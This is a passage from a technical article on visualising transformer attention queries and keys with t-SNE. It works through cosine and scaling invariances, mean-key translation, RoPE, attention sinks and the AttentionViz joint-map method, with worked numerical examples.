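cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) = m² + (1 − m²) cos(zᵢ, zⱼ).

This has the form α + β cos θ with a positive β, so the affinities are the same as those of the zᵢ alone. If m² = 0.9, cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 between the remaining parts become 0.99, 0.98 and 0.91. The map would be the same for both sets, although the second might make all the vectors look nearly identical.

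Geometrically, the common part cancels in every difference xᵢ − xⱼ, so it only shrinks the cloud of points by a factor of √(1 − m²), and scale doesn't affect t-SNE. The finished plot is therefore the same if the starting positions are too. PCA starting positions normally are the same, because PCA first subtracts the mean, which removes the common part, and Debian's copy of scikit-learn's t-SNE code, *_t_sne.py*, then rescales the result to a standard size.

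If some vectors lie closer to the common direction than others, that direction can change the order of their cosine similarities. Suppose it accounts for 50% of the squared length of vector a, 90% of b and 10% of c. The remaining parts of a and b are perpendicular, while those of a and c have a cosine of 0.5. The full cosines are 0.67 between a and b and 0.56 between a and c, so b would count as the closer neighbour of a on a map, although a and b share only the direction common to every vector. This matters for a map of queries and keys because a direction may be common to all the keys and absent from the queries.

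Subtracting the mean before taking cosines removes a common offset, but it also changes what the cosines measure. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Their mean is (10, 0), and subtracting it gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Since PCA normally subtracts the mean, a pipeline that runs PCA and then uses cosine distance, as *Perturbation Dose Responses* did, compares directions from the centre of the data. The resulting map may therefore disagree with the cosines of the original vectors.

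### Raw vectors, unit vectors and the "cosine" setting

Everything so far assumes that the vectors have length 1 and that t-SNE uses Euclidean distance. People often run it on raw vectors instead, or select "cosine" as the distance in a software library. The three choices put different quantities into the exponent, where t-SNE divides them by 2σ²:

| Input | Quantity in the exponent | Do lengths affect the affinities? | Does adding a constant to all cosines change the affinities? |
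|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors, Euclidean distance | \|a\|² + \|b\|² − 2\|a\|\|b\| cos θ | Yes | Usually, unless all lengths are equal |
| Unit vectors, Euclidean distance | 2 − 2 cos θ | No | No |
| "Cosine" setting in scikit-learn | (1 − cos θ)² | No | Usually |

The last row comes from an easily missed detail in scikit-learn's code. t-SNE needs squared Euclidean distances, so scikit-learn squares the distances it computes, whichever measure the user selects. For cosine, this gives (1 − cos θ)². In a comment in the source file, the developers write that they are "Not sure of the implication of using a different metric."

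Users are unlikely to learn this from the documentation. scikit-learn's *TSNE* states that the software interprets "euclidean" as squared Euclidean distance, but it doesn't mention squaring cosine distances. The page for an older release, *sklearn.manifold.TSNE*, lists a square_distances option as deprecated, and version 1.9 has no such option.

NVIDIA's *TSNE* documentation covers a version that runs on graphics processors. This version also squares distances by default, but users can turn squaring off, and the documentation says they probably should for anything other than Euclidean distance. With squaring off, the exponent contains 1 − cos θ, which is half the squared Euclidean distance between unit vectors, 2 − 2 cos θ. Refitting σ cancels the factor of one half, so the affinities are the same as for unit vectors with Euclidean distance.

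openTSNE is harder to pin down. Its option for a fixed σ squares whatever distance it receives. The usual option, based on perplexity, passes the distances to a separate routine without telling it which measure they came from, so that routine can't treat cosine differently from Euclidean distance. Different packages also supply the distances below and above 1,000 points, and they may not define "cosine" in the same way.

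Squaring the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, keeps a point's neighbours in the same order because the distance is never negative, but it changes how much affinity each neighbour gets. For a small angle θ in radians, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so its square is about θ⁴/4. The fourth power is very flat near zero and then rises steeply, so neighbours at small angles get similar affinities, and affinity then falls off more abruptly than it does with Euclidean distance between unit vectors.

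The next table gives the affinities of three neighbours whose cosines are 0.1 apart, with σ fitted to a perplexity of 2.3 in every case:

| Cosines | Unit vectors, Euclidean distance | scikit-learn's "cosine" setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.89, 0.79 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 61.5%, 32.5%, 6.0% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 64.3%, 28.4%, 7.3% |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 66.1%, 25.3%, 8.6% |

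With unit vectors, the three rows are identical. Under the "cosine" setting, adding the same constant to every cosine changes the affinities. The differences are modest here and are largest when the nearest neighbour has a cosine close to 1.

A direction that all vectors share equally still has no effect with cosine similarity. It turns 1 − cos θ into (1 − m²)(1 − cos θ), which multiplies every distance by the same number, and t-SNE corrects for that through σ. Noise that shrinks all cosines towards zero does have an effect.

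Another problem with scikit-learn's "cosine" setting is that vector lengths can still influence the layout, because the default starting positions come from a PCA of the raw vectors, whatever distance the user selects. Dividing every vector by its length first and then using Euclidean distance avoids both problems. It also works the same way across libraries, and a reader of the paper can tell exactly which kernel the map used.

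### What cosine leaves out

Dividing each query and key by its length discards the norms, which affect a head's attention scores. For example, a long key might have a norm of 3 and a cosine of 0.5 with the query, while a short key has a norm of 1 and a cosine of 0.9. Their scores are proportional to norm times cosine, which is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the long key and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the short one. The long key therefore gets more attention whatever the query's norm, even though the short key is nearer to the query once all the vectors are scaled to unit length.

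The query's norm decides how large the difference in attention is:

| Norm of the query | Attention on the long key | Nearer key, raw vectors | Nearer key, unit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.5% | Short | Short |
| 8 | 64.6% | Long | Short |
| 40 | 95.3% | Long | Short |

Three queries that point in the same direction become the same point when scaled to unit length, even though the first spreads its attention almost evenly and the last puts nearly all of it on one key. Keeping the norms doesn't fully solve the problem either. With raw vectors, the long key is nearer only if the query's norm is above about 6.7. Below that, the Euclidean distance penalty on long keys outweighs the higher score.

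How much this matters depends on the model. Yeh and colleagues measured the rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product for the heads of four models, as part of a method that first shifts and rescales the queries and keys. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two measures rank pairs in exactly opposite orders. The averages were −0.938 for BERT, −0.792 for GPT-2, and −0.873 and −0.884 for two versions of the image model ViT. They also tried Euclidean distance for their t-SNE and UMAP maps, and it generally gave weaker correlations.

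These results support cosine as the better default, especially for BERT, but they are weaker evidence about individual queries. A rank correlation covers pairs with low scores as well as high ones, whereas most of a query's attention may go to two or three keys. Cosine distance could therefore rank most pairs well and still put the wrong key first. GPT-2 calls for the most caution because its correlation is the weakest and because Yeh and colleagues found heads in it whose queries and keys had very different average norms.

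### Is cosine worth preserving?

Even a perfect map of cosines would be of limited use if the cosines were arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that they can be. They studied matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 3 changes the cosines but leaves all the predictions the same.

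Whether training determines the rescaling depends on how it penalises large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two matrices, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. For one rescaling, Steck and colleagues derive a cosine of exactly 0 between any two different items, as if no item resembled any other. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and the cosines between items looked very different under three reasonable rescalings of the same model. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines.

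An attention head has even more freedom. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that applying any invertible matrix to a head's queries, and the inverse of its transpose to the keys, leaves every attention weight unchanged. Stretching one coordinate is the simplest case:

| Version of the head | q | k₁ | k₂ | Dot products | Cosines with q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 and 3 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
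| First coordinate × 3 in q, ÷ 3 in keys | (3, 1) | (0.67, 1) | (0.33, 2) | 3 and 3 | 0.79 and 0.47 |
| First coordinate ÷ 3 in q, × 3 in keys | (0.33, 1) | (6, 1) | (3, 2) | 3 and 3 | 0.47 and 0.79 |

All three versions divide the query's attention equally between the two keys, but by cosine similarity k₁ is nearer to the query in the second version and k₂ is nearer in the third. t-SNE would therefore work from different neighbours for three heads that behave identically.

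*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes that only the combined query–key product is a property of the head itself. Anything measured from the query or key matrix alone describes one parameterisation of the head. That includes the cosine similarity between two keys, and therefore every cluster of keys on a t-SNE map.

Some designs leave less freedom to change the queries and keys without changing their dot products. If several query heads share one set of keys, any change to the keys must be offset in the queries of all those heads. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, which rules out changes that mix the pairs arbitrarily. Each pair can still be multiplied by its own factor in the queries and divided by the same factor in the keys, so the cosines can still change.

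Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect of a change of this kind in two small image classifiers, not in attention heads. Cain applied an invertible matrix to a hidden layer and its inverse to the next layer, so the predictions stayed the same. In the network trained on handwritten digits, cosines changed by 0.13 on average, and the overlap between each point's ten nearest neighbours before and after was 0.72. The overlap was almost the same in the second network, which was trained on photographs.

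An overlap of 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the 10 neighbours stayed the same, so about one in six changed. Cain's figure of roughly 28% is too high because the overlap is a Jaccard index, which divides the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in either. A change of one in six is still substantial for a method that works from lists of neighbours. The size of the effect also depends on the matrix Cain chose. The experiment shows that a network's neighbours can change this much without affecting its output. It doesn't measure how far the cosines in a normally trained network are from some correct value.

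In a reply to Steck and colleagues, Bouhsine accepts their mathematics but attributes the problem to training rather than to cosine similarity itself. If a model normalises its vectors during training, the coordinates can't be freely rescaled, because rescaling would generally give the vectors the wrong length. Normalising afterwards doesn't help, because training has already settled on one of the many possible scalings. Both papers therefore lead to the same conclusion about a standard attention head, which is trained on plain dot products. Dividing its queries and keys by their lengths just before running t-SNE makes the map easier to interpret, but it doesn't make the cosines any less arbitrary.

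Training probably doesn't pick a scaling at random. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, applies to the query and key matrices separately, so it should discourage very lopsided versions of a head. A similar penalty gave Steck and colleagues a unique solution, but they leave open whether that solution gives the best similarities. They expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, since different layers can be subject to different penalties.

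One proposed remedy is to compare items by the model's predictions instead of by the learned vectors. For an attention head, this would mean comparing two keys by the scores they receive from a fixed set of queries. These scores are dot products, so they are the same in every equivalent version of the head.

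## Where queries and keys lie in trained models

In most heads that researchers have measured, the queries cluster in one region of the space and the keys in another. A query therefore points in much the same direction as other queries, but may be nearly perpendicular even to the key it attends to most. These findings come from calculations on the full vectors, without t-SNE. Many are by-products of research on saving memory, because a model that generates text stores the key of every earlier token, and engineers want to know which keys it can discard or skip.

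### Two separate clouds

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, ran long documents through three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They computed the cosine between the mean query and the mean key in four layers, leaving out the first key of each text:

| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
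| Ministral 3 8B | −0.72 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.15 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

The two means are 126° to 136° apart in Llama and Ministral, and roughly at right angles in Qwen3. These figures are averages over inputs of different lengths, with a standard deviation of at most 0.15.

In *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing*, Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues (2025) examined one head of a Llama 3 model, head 28 in layer 17. Its queries and keys lay on opposite sides of the origin, and their dot products were almost always negative. The researchers sorted the keys into 1,024 clusters by direction and assigned each query to the nearest cluster centre. Some clusters received up to 10% of the queries, whereas an even spread would have given each about 0.1%. Standard search methods, which look for a query's matches among the keys in the nearest clusters, worked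 poorly here.

Park, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *KEYDIFF*, checked heads across all layers and did most of their geometric analysis on Llama 3.2 3B. Most queries were at a small angle to the mean query, and most keys were at a small angle to the mean key. Norms varied little. The mean query and mean key had a negative cosine in every head, and they present this as a rule for text-generating transformers. The Qwen3 figures contradict that rule. Their average cosine is slightly above zero, so at least one Qwen3 head must have a positive cosine.

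Unlike Llama, Qwen3 normalises the queries and keys of each head before comparing them, but none of these studies tests whether that explains the difference. Qwen3's queries and keys do seem to form tight clouds. *TriAttention* (2026) divides the length of the mean vector by the mean length of the vectors. This ratio approaches 1 when the vectors all point the same way, and in Qwen3 8B it was close to 1 in the vast majority of heads. However, *TriAttention* measures the ratio before the RoPE rotation, while Chen and colleagues took their cosines after it, so the two results can't simply be combined.

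### Matching pairs with small cosines

A head can work well when nearly all its dot products are negative, because attention depends on how a key's score compares with the scores of the other keys. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe matching queries and keys as roughly perpendicular. The dot product of a matching pair is then near zero, which is higher than the negative scores of the other pairs.

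Chen and colleagues found small cosines even between the best-matched queries and keys. For their detailed plots, they took inputs of 8,192 tokens and compared the last 256 queries of one head with 7,935 earlier keys. For a wider comparison, they reported the range of cosines in each layer, leaving out the lowest and highest 0.1%. This range could miss some important pairs, because 0.1% of 7,935 keys is about eight, and a query may put most of its attention on eight keys. In most of the heads that Mazaré and colleagues examined, 256 keys out of 100,000 received most of the attention, not counting the first key and the most recent ones.

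A small cosine can still produce a large attention weight because the norms are large. Chen and colleagues cite typical norms of 15 to 20 in heads with 128 coordinates. If a query and two keys all have norm 16, and the keys' cosines with the query differ by 0.1, their scores differ by 16 × 16 × 0.1/√128 = 2.26. The key with the higher cosine then gets 9.6 times as much attention as the other.

To prove how many keys a memory-saving method must keep, Chen and colleagues constructed an artificial set of vectors with similar geometry. In simplified form, with all vectors of length r, the i-th matching pair is

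kᵢ = r(√α uᵢ + √β e + √(1−α−β) e_K)

qᵢ = r(√α uᵢ − √β e + √(1−α−β) e_Q).

The direction uᵢ belongs to that pair alone. All the vectors share the direction e, but keys point one way along it and queries the other. The last term brings each vector up to length r, using one direction for keys and another for queries. If all these directions are perpendicular, the cosines are:

- α − β between a query and its matching key
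- −β between a query and any other key
- 1 − α between two different queries.

Take α = 0.5 and β = 0.4 as an illustration. A matching pair then has a cosine of 0.1 and a non-matching pair −0.4. With r = 16 and 128 coordinates, one query could divide its attention as follows:

| Keys | Cosine with the query | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 non-matching keys | −0.4 | −9.05 | 1.1% in total |
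| A first key of almost zero length | Any | About 0 | 9.3% |
| The matching key | 0.1 | 2.26 | 89.6% |

The matching key gets nearly 90% of the attention although it is 84° away from the query.

In real heads, subtracting the means can make such matches easier to see. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) examines heads that compare the current position in a string with a target length. The researchers subtracted the mean key from every key and the mean query from every query before computing cosine similarities. The highest similarities were between queries at a position and keys for the same length, with a slight skew in one head.

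### Attention sinks

Removing the matching key in the table raises the first key's share of attention from 9% to about 90%. This key acts as an attention sink, a token that receives much attention whatever the query. The usual explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to retrieve must still put its attention on some token, and the sink receives it with little effect on the head's output. The sink is usually the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text.

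Sinks are the extreme case of a broader pattern. In Llama 3.2 3B, Park, Jones and colleagues found that the keys least similar to the others tended to receive the most attention. The rank correlation between dissimilarity and attention averaged 0.94 and was at least 0.89 in every layer they reported. *Q-Filters* (2025) uses a related pattern. Each head has one main direction, and how far a key extends along it helps predict how much attention later queries will give that key.

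Researchers disagree about why the first key attracts so much attention. Wertheimer and colleagues emphasise its short length, which puts it near the origin and gives it a dot product near zero with every query. *SinkRouter* (2026) also reports short first keys, but attributes their attention to direction, because they form an isolated cluster that queries can align with. Park, Jones and colleagues argue that a short key can receive the most attention only if it is as parallel to the queries as possible. The example above shows that this isn't necessary, because a score of zero is enough when the other keys score around −9. The two explanations are compatible, and a short key that also points towards the queries would score even higher.

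Park, Choi and Lee (2026), in *ValueDiff*, measured the first key in 11 models, using 20 prompts of 2,048 tokens. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Average attention on the first token | Cosine between the first key and the mean of the other keys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | −0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | −0.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41% | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3% | 0.14 |
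| GPT-OSS 20B | 3% | 0.66 |

Park, Choi and Lee treat a key as an outlier if its cosine with the mean key is negative. By that test, the first token's key is an outlier in Llama and Gemma 2 but not in the other four models. The test may be too strict. In Qwen3 4B, the first token gets 41% of the attention, and its key has a cosine of 0.18 with the mean, which is an angle of about 80°. That is far from the other keys if they lie close to their mean. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) counts sink keys as outliers when their cosine with the mean key is near zero.

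GPT-OSS has a built-in substitute for an attention sink. Each head's softmax includes a learned score that belongs to no token. This score can absorb attention, but it has no key, so it can't appear on a t-SNE map.

Heads within one model also differ. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), sink keys are nearly the same for every input and occupy a small subspace of their own. In some heads the queries align with that subspace, which creates the sink. In other heads the queries align better with the ordinary keys, and attention depends more on content.

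### What RoPE does to the clouds

Most current language models use RoPE to encode each token's position. In a query or key at position m, RoPE rotates the i-th pair of coordinates by the angle mθᵢ, where θᵢ is that pair's rotation speed. The speeds range from one radian per token down to a tiny fraction of a radian. Since RoPE rotates queries and keys in the same way, their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens but not on their absolute positions.

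Rotation doesn't change a vector's norm, but it does separate identical vectors at different positions. If wᵢ is the share of a vector's squared length in pair i, two copies of it placed n tokens apart have a cosine of

Σᵢ wᵢ cos(nθᵢ).

Suppose a key has half its squared length in a pair of dimensions that rotates at 1 radian per token and half in a pair that rotates at 0.001. After three tokens, the fast pair has turned almost halfway round and the slow pair has barely moved. The cosine between the key's original and rotated versions is (−0.99 + 1.00)/2, or about zero. A cloud of vectors with most of their length in slow pairs stays together over a much longer span of tokens.

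Wertheimer and colleagues measured the effect in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. Before rotation, two queries or two keys from the same head generally had a cosine close to 1. In Llama 3, a single direction accounted for over 75% of a cloud's total squared length on average, ranging from about half to nearly all. RoPE spread the clouds out, but they stayed separate up to the model's training length (8,000 tokens for Llama 3). Beyond that, they gradually overlapped. In a PCA plot of one head at 64,000 tokens, the gap between queries and keys disappeared. Attention on the first token also collapsed in long texts, because more and more ordinary keys had positive dot products with the queries.

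However, RoPE doesn't seem to make the first key a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) gave the first key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, and this did not substantially reduce the sink in any of the five models tested.

An attention head uses the dot products of queries and keys after rotation. The dot product of a query and a key before rotation is the one the head would use if both tokens were at the same position. Rotated vectors are therefore the right ones to map when studying attention itself, but their clusters mix content with position. Mazaré and colleagues found that keys from different stretches of a text fell into different clusters, and that undoing the rotation reduced this bias. They clustered the unrotated keys but still computed attention from the rotated ones.

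Whether to map vectors before or after rotation matters most in heads that attend to tokens a fixed distance back. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) shows that in these heads the unrotated queries, keys or both are nearly identical for all tokens. The differences in attention come mainly from RoPE. A map of the unrotated vectors would magnify any small differences in content and leave out the effect of position.

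Yeh and colleagues mapped queries and keys from BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, which don't use RoPE, so they didn't have to choose between vectors from before and after the rotation. For newer models that use RoPE, a caption needs to specify which of the two the researchers plotted.

### How many directions each cloud fills

Two clouds can also differ in shape. Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, tracked the effective dimension of queries and keys during training. Their measure is the participation ratio,

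PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. Four equal variances give a PR of 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.7. The variances are taken around the mean, so PR describes the shape of a cloud and ignores its distance from the origin.

Thirty-six small models were trained on character-level text, one for each combination of three depths, three initialisations of the query and key matrices, and four random seeds. Averaging over the seeds left 54 histories, each following one layer through training. The effective dimension of the queries grew in 49 of them, and that of the keys shrank in 50. The query dimension minus the key dimension increased in all 54.

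Gupta and colleagues also intervened during training to test whether the shape of the keys affects attention. When they repeatedly shrank the weaker directions of the key matrix, the entropy of the attention weights fell from 2.19 to 2.08, meaning attention became more concentrated. When they repeatedly reset the matrix to its initial spread, entropy rose to 2.29. Entropy moved in these same directions in all five seeds.

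The trend did not carry over to most public models. Among six series of saved training checkpoints, the difference increased in only one, Pythia 70M, and in only 17 of 116 layers. In GPT-2 small, it rose sharply at the start of training and then shrank. Gupta and colleagues conclude that their small models probably show an early phase of training. They also computed PR for whole layers, with all heads combined, so the results don't show which cloud is broader in any particular head. Finding out requires measuring the spread in that head directly, especially since t-SNE evens out differences in spread.

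### Why a query's neighbours are mostly queries

For a joint map, which shows the queries and keys of a head together, the separation between the clouds matters more than their shapes. In the artificial example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, two different queries have a cosine of 0.5. With all norms at 16, the distances from a query are:

| Compared with | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Another query | 0.5 | 16.0 |
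| Its matching key | 0.1 | 21.5 |
| Any other key | −0.4 | 26.8 |

The query is farther from the one key that receives nearly all its attention than from any other query. Real clouds are often tighter than this, which would widen the gap.

When t-SNE maps 5,000 queries and 5,000 keys at a perplexity of 30, it keeps about 90 neighbours for each point. If the query and key clouds are well separated, a query's neighbours are all queries and a key's are all keys, so every affinity between a query and a key is zero. Nothing then pulls a query towards the keys it attends to, and the position of the queries relative to the keys depends only on the starting layout and on repulsion. The map can still show similarities among queries and among keys.

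Some heads have looser or overlapping query and key clouds, and a joint map of their vectors may contain some neighbourhoods with both queries and keys. Typically, though, an untreated joint map shows almost nothing about which keys a query attends to. Researchers can bring the clouds together before running t-SNE by adding the same vector to every key, which leaves all attention weights unchanged.

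## How queries and keys are put on one map

Yeh and colleagues introduced the joint map in AttentionViz. They wanted a short distance between a query and a key to indicate strong attention, so before projecting the vectors, AttentionViz adjusts them in two ways that leave attention weights unchanged. For one head, the steps are:

1. Run the model on a sample of inputs and collect every token's query and key.
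2. Multiply all queries by a constant c and all keys by 1/c (query-key scaling).
3. Add one vector to all the keys, so that the mean key lands on the mean query (key translation).
4. Project queries and keys together with t-SNE, UMAP or PCA.

Yeh and colleagues used 200 sentences for each language map but far fewer inputs for the image models: ten images per head for ViT-32 (1,000 points) and four for ViT-16, which cuts images into smaller patches (1,576 points). By default, queries are green and keys are pink.

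### Moving the keys

Key translation works because the softmax ignores a constant added to all its scores. If every key of a head gains the same vector v, the score of key j for a query q becomes

q·(kⱼ + v)/√d = q·kⱼ/√d + q·v/√d.

The last term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax, and v does not affect the attention weights.

The distances do change. In the toy head with one query and three keys, adding v = (−2, −2, 0, 0) puts k₂ exactly where the query is:

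| Key | Attention weight | Dot product before | Dot product after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 11.7% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 |
| k₂ | 86.7% | 8 | 4 | 2.83 | 0 |
| k₃ | 1.6% | 0 | −4 | 2.83 | 4.90 |

Before the shift, the nearest key received 11.7% of the attention. Afterwards, ranking the keys by distance gives the same order as ranking them by attention, but this v is hand-picked. AttentionViz would align the mean key with the query, which gives v = (−0.67, 0, 0, 0.67). With that shift, k₁ is still the nearest key, at a distance of 0.94 against 2.49 for k₂. Aligning the means brings the clouds together but doesn't guarantee that the key with the most attention is the closest.

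Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested the invariance on trained models. The language models RoBERTa and BART add a learned constant vector, called a bias, to every key, and another to every query. When the researchers replaced all the key biases with random numbers between −5 and 5, the models' final vectors for 100 sentences changed by at most 0.0001, which they put down to rounding. With RoBERTa-large, they also measured accuracy on three text classification tasks:

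| Task | Original model | Random key biases | Random query biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 70.1% |
| MNLI | 90.6% | 90.6% | 41.0% |
| QQP | 92.1% | 92.1% | 64.3% |

Queries can't move freely because adding a vector u to a query adds u·kⱼ to its score for key j, which differs from key to key. AttentionViz therefore moves the keys to the queries instead. In general, only the keys are free to shift, although Cynthia Chen's project page *Visualizing Attention*, which extends the AttentionViz work, describes both as free to shift.

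Since v can be anything, readers can't infer anything about how attention is distributed from the gap between the two clouds on an untreated map. The gap does matter for methods that search for matching keys by direction. *MagicPIG* (Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2024) uses such a search to speed up text generation, and subtracts the mean key from every key first. Without that step, a query could retrieve fewer than 0.1% of the keys, because queries and keys pointed in nearly opposite directions, and accuracy on tasks that require finding a fact in a long text fell almost to zero. *WildCat* (Schröder and Mackey, 2026), which approximates attention with a small subset of keys, also subtracts the mean key, and it rescales queries and keys by scaling one up and the other down.

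Both methods move the mean key to the origin, whereas AttentionViz moves it to the mean query. This choice changes the cosines but not the attention.

### An example with opposed clouds

In a joint PCA plot of one Llama 3.1 8B head, Chen, Feng and colleagues found queries and keys shifted apart along a common direction but otherwise distributed in similar ways, at different scales. A simple example with equal scales captures the shift. Let

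q = r − m and k = s + m,

where r, s and m all have length 1, and r and s are at right angles to m. The vectors r and s carry the content that differs from token to token, while m is the same for the whole head. Queries and keys then all have length √2, and the dot product is

q·k = r·s − 1.

A matching query and key with r·s = 0.9 have a dot product of −0.1 and a cosine of −0.1/2 = −0.05. Two unrelated queries, whose r vectors are at right angles, have a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 0.5. By cosine, a query is therefore much closer to an unrelated query than to its matching key.

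Adding −2m to every key changes k to s − m. The dot product of the matching pair rises to 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 and its cosine to 0.95. Every key's dot product with the query rises by exactly 2, so the attention weights don't change.

The next table compares this with other treatments. "Unrelated" means that the content vectors are at right angles.

| Treatment | Matching query and key | Unrelated query and key | Two unrelated queries | Two unrelated keys |
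|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean key moved to the origin | 0.64 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean key moved to the mean query | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both means moved to the origin | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the AttentionViz treatment (third row), unrelated vectors have the same cosine whether they are queries or keys, so which vectors are near each other depends only on their content. When all vectors have unit length, each cosine in the third row is 0.5 plus half the corresponding cosine in the last row, so t-SNE computes the same affinities for both rows.

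The last row is the treatment in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, where the researchers subtracted the mean query as well as the mean key. In this example that does no harm, since every key has the same component along m. In a real head it removes q̄·kⱼ from the score of key j, writing q̄ for the mean query. That term is the part of the score that a key gets from queries in general, so cosines taken after this step leave out how popular a key is overall. (This follows from the algebra. The paper doesn't discuss it.)

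Translation doesn't solve the problem of norms. Suppose the first key in the example is zero and acts as an attention sink. Its dot product with every query is 0, slightly above the −0.1 of a matching key, so it gets slightly more attention. After translation, the sink key becomes −2m and has a cosine of 0.71 with every query. The matching key has a cosine of 0.95, so it would count as nearer. The sink key has the larger dot product only because it is now longer, with a length of 2 against 1.41, and cosine ignores length.

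### Scaling queries against keys

Queries and keys in real heads often have very different norms. Yeh and colleagues subtracted the mean key norm from the mean query norm in each head and averaged the results over all heads, which gave −4.59 for GPT-2 and 0.41 for BERT. In many early GPT-2 heads the keys were longer than the queries, and some query and key clouds stayed well apart even after key translation. None of the researchers they interviewed could explain the difference in norms. The averages may hide some of this difference because heads with longer queries cancel heads with longer keys, so BERT's 0.41 doesn't mean that the norms match in every head.

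A norm gap like this has no effect on attention by itself. Multiplying all queries by c and all keys by 1/c leaves every dot product unchanged:

(cq)·(k/c) = q·k.

A head with queries of length 2 and keys of length 8 can behave exactly like one in which both have length 4, but the two heads look different on a map. Queries much shorter than the keys may form a tiny cluster inside a loose cloud of keys.

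With cosine distance, scaling does nothing on its own, because making a vector longer or shorter doesn't turn it. It matters only in combination with translation, as Yeh and colleagues point out. To see why, write k̄ for the mean key. After scaling, the mean query is c q̄ and the mean key is k̄/c, so aligning them turns each key into

k′ = c q̄ + (k − k̄)/c.

Dividing by c doesn't affect directions, and it gives a simpler picture. The cosines on the map are those between the original queries q and the vectors

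q̄ + (k − k̄)/c².

Scaling by c therefore has the same effect on cosines as leaving the queries unchanged and shrinking the key cloud around the shared mean by a factor of c². The scaling must come before the translation, because scaling afterwards would leave all cosines unchanged and move the two means apart again. The maps on Chen's project page use the correct order.

The example with opposed clouds shows what c does. There q̄ = −m and k̄ = m, assuming that the content vectors average to zero:

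| c | Matching query and key | Unrelated query and key | Two unrelated queries | Two unrelated keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.94 |

At c = 2 the keys bunch up so tightly that a key is closer to unrelated keys (0.94) than to its matching query (0.84). At c = 0.5 the keys spread out, and the matching query is by far the nearest vector to a key. All three versions produce the same attention weights.

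### Choosing c

Yeh and colleagues choose c so that high dot products go with short distances, especially among the closest pairs. Chen's page gives the details and compares three ways of doing it:

- Weighted correlation: for each head, set a threshold D at the 0.5th percentile of the distances. Keep the query-key pairs with a distance dᵢ below D, give each a weight of (D − dᵢ)², and choose the c whose weighted correlation between dot product and distance is closest to −1.
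- Scaled weighted correlation: do the same, but also count the pairs below the threshold across all heads and normalise the correlations for each c by that count.
- Norm ratio: set c from the ratio of the median query norm to the median key norm, without computing a correlation.

The weighted correlation is

weighted-corr(x, y, w) = cov(x, y; w) / √(cov(x, x; w) · cov(y, y; w)),

where x holds the dot products, y the distances and w the weights, and cov is the weighted covariance. With a threshold of 0.4, a pair at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.09 and a pair at 0.3 has a weight of 0.01, so the closer pair counts nine times as much. The emphasis on close pairs suits t-SNE, which works mostly from near neighbours.

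The norm ratio contains a slip. Chen sets c to the square root of the query norm divided by the key norm, but since c multiplies the queries, the ratio has to be the other way up:

c = √(median key norm / median query norm).

With query norms of 2 and key norms of 8, this gives c = 2 and norms of 4 and 4. The formula on the page would give c = 0.5 and norms of 1 and 16, widening the gap. Even with the right formula, equal norms don't guarantee clouds of equal size, because part of each norm comes from the cloud's distance from the origin. For example, if queries and keys both have a root-mean-square length of 10, but the mean query has length 9.9 and the mean key has length 6, the queries spread only about 1.4 around their mean and the keys spread 8.

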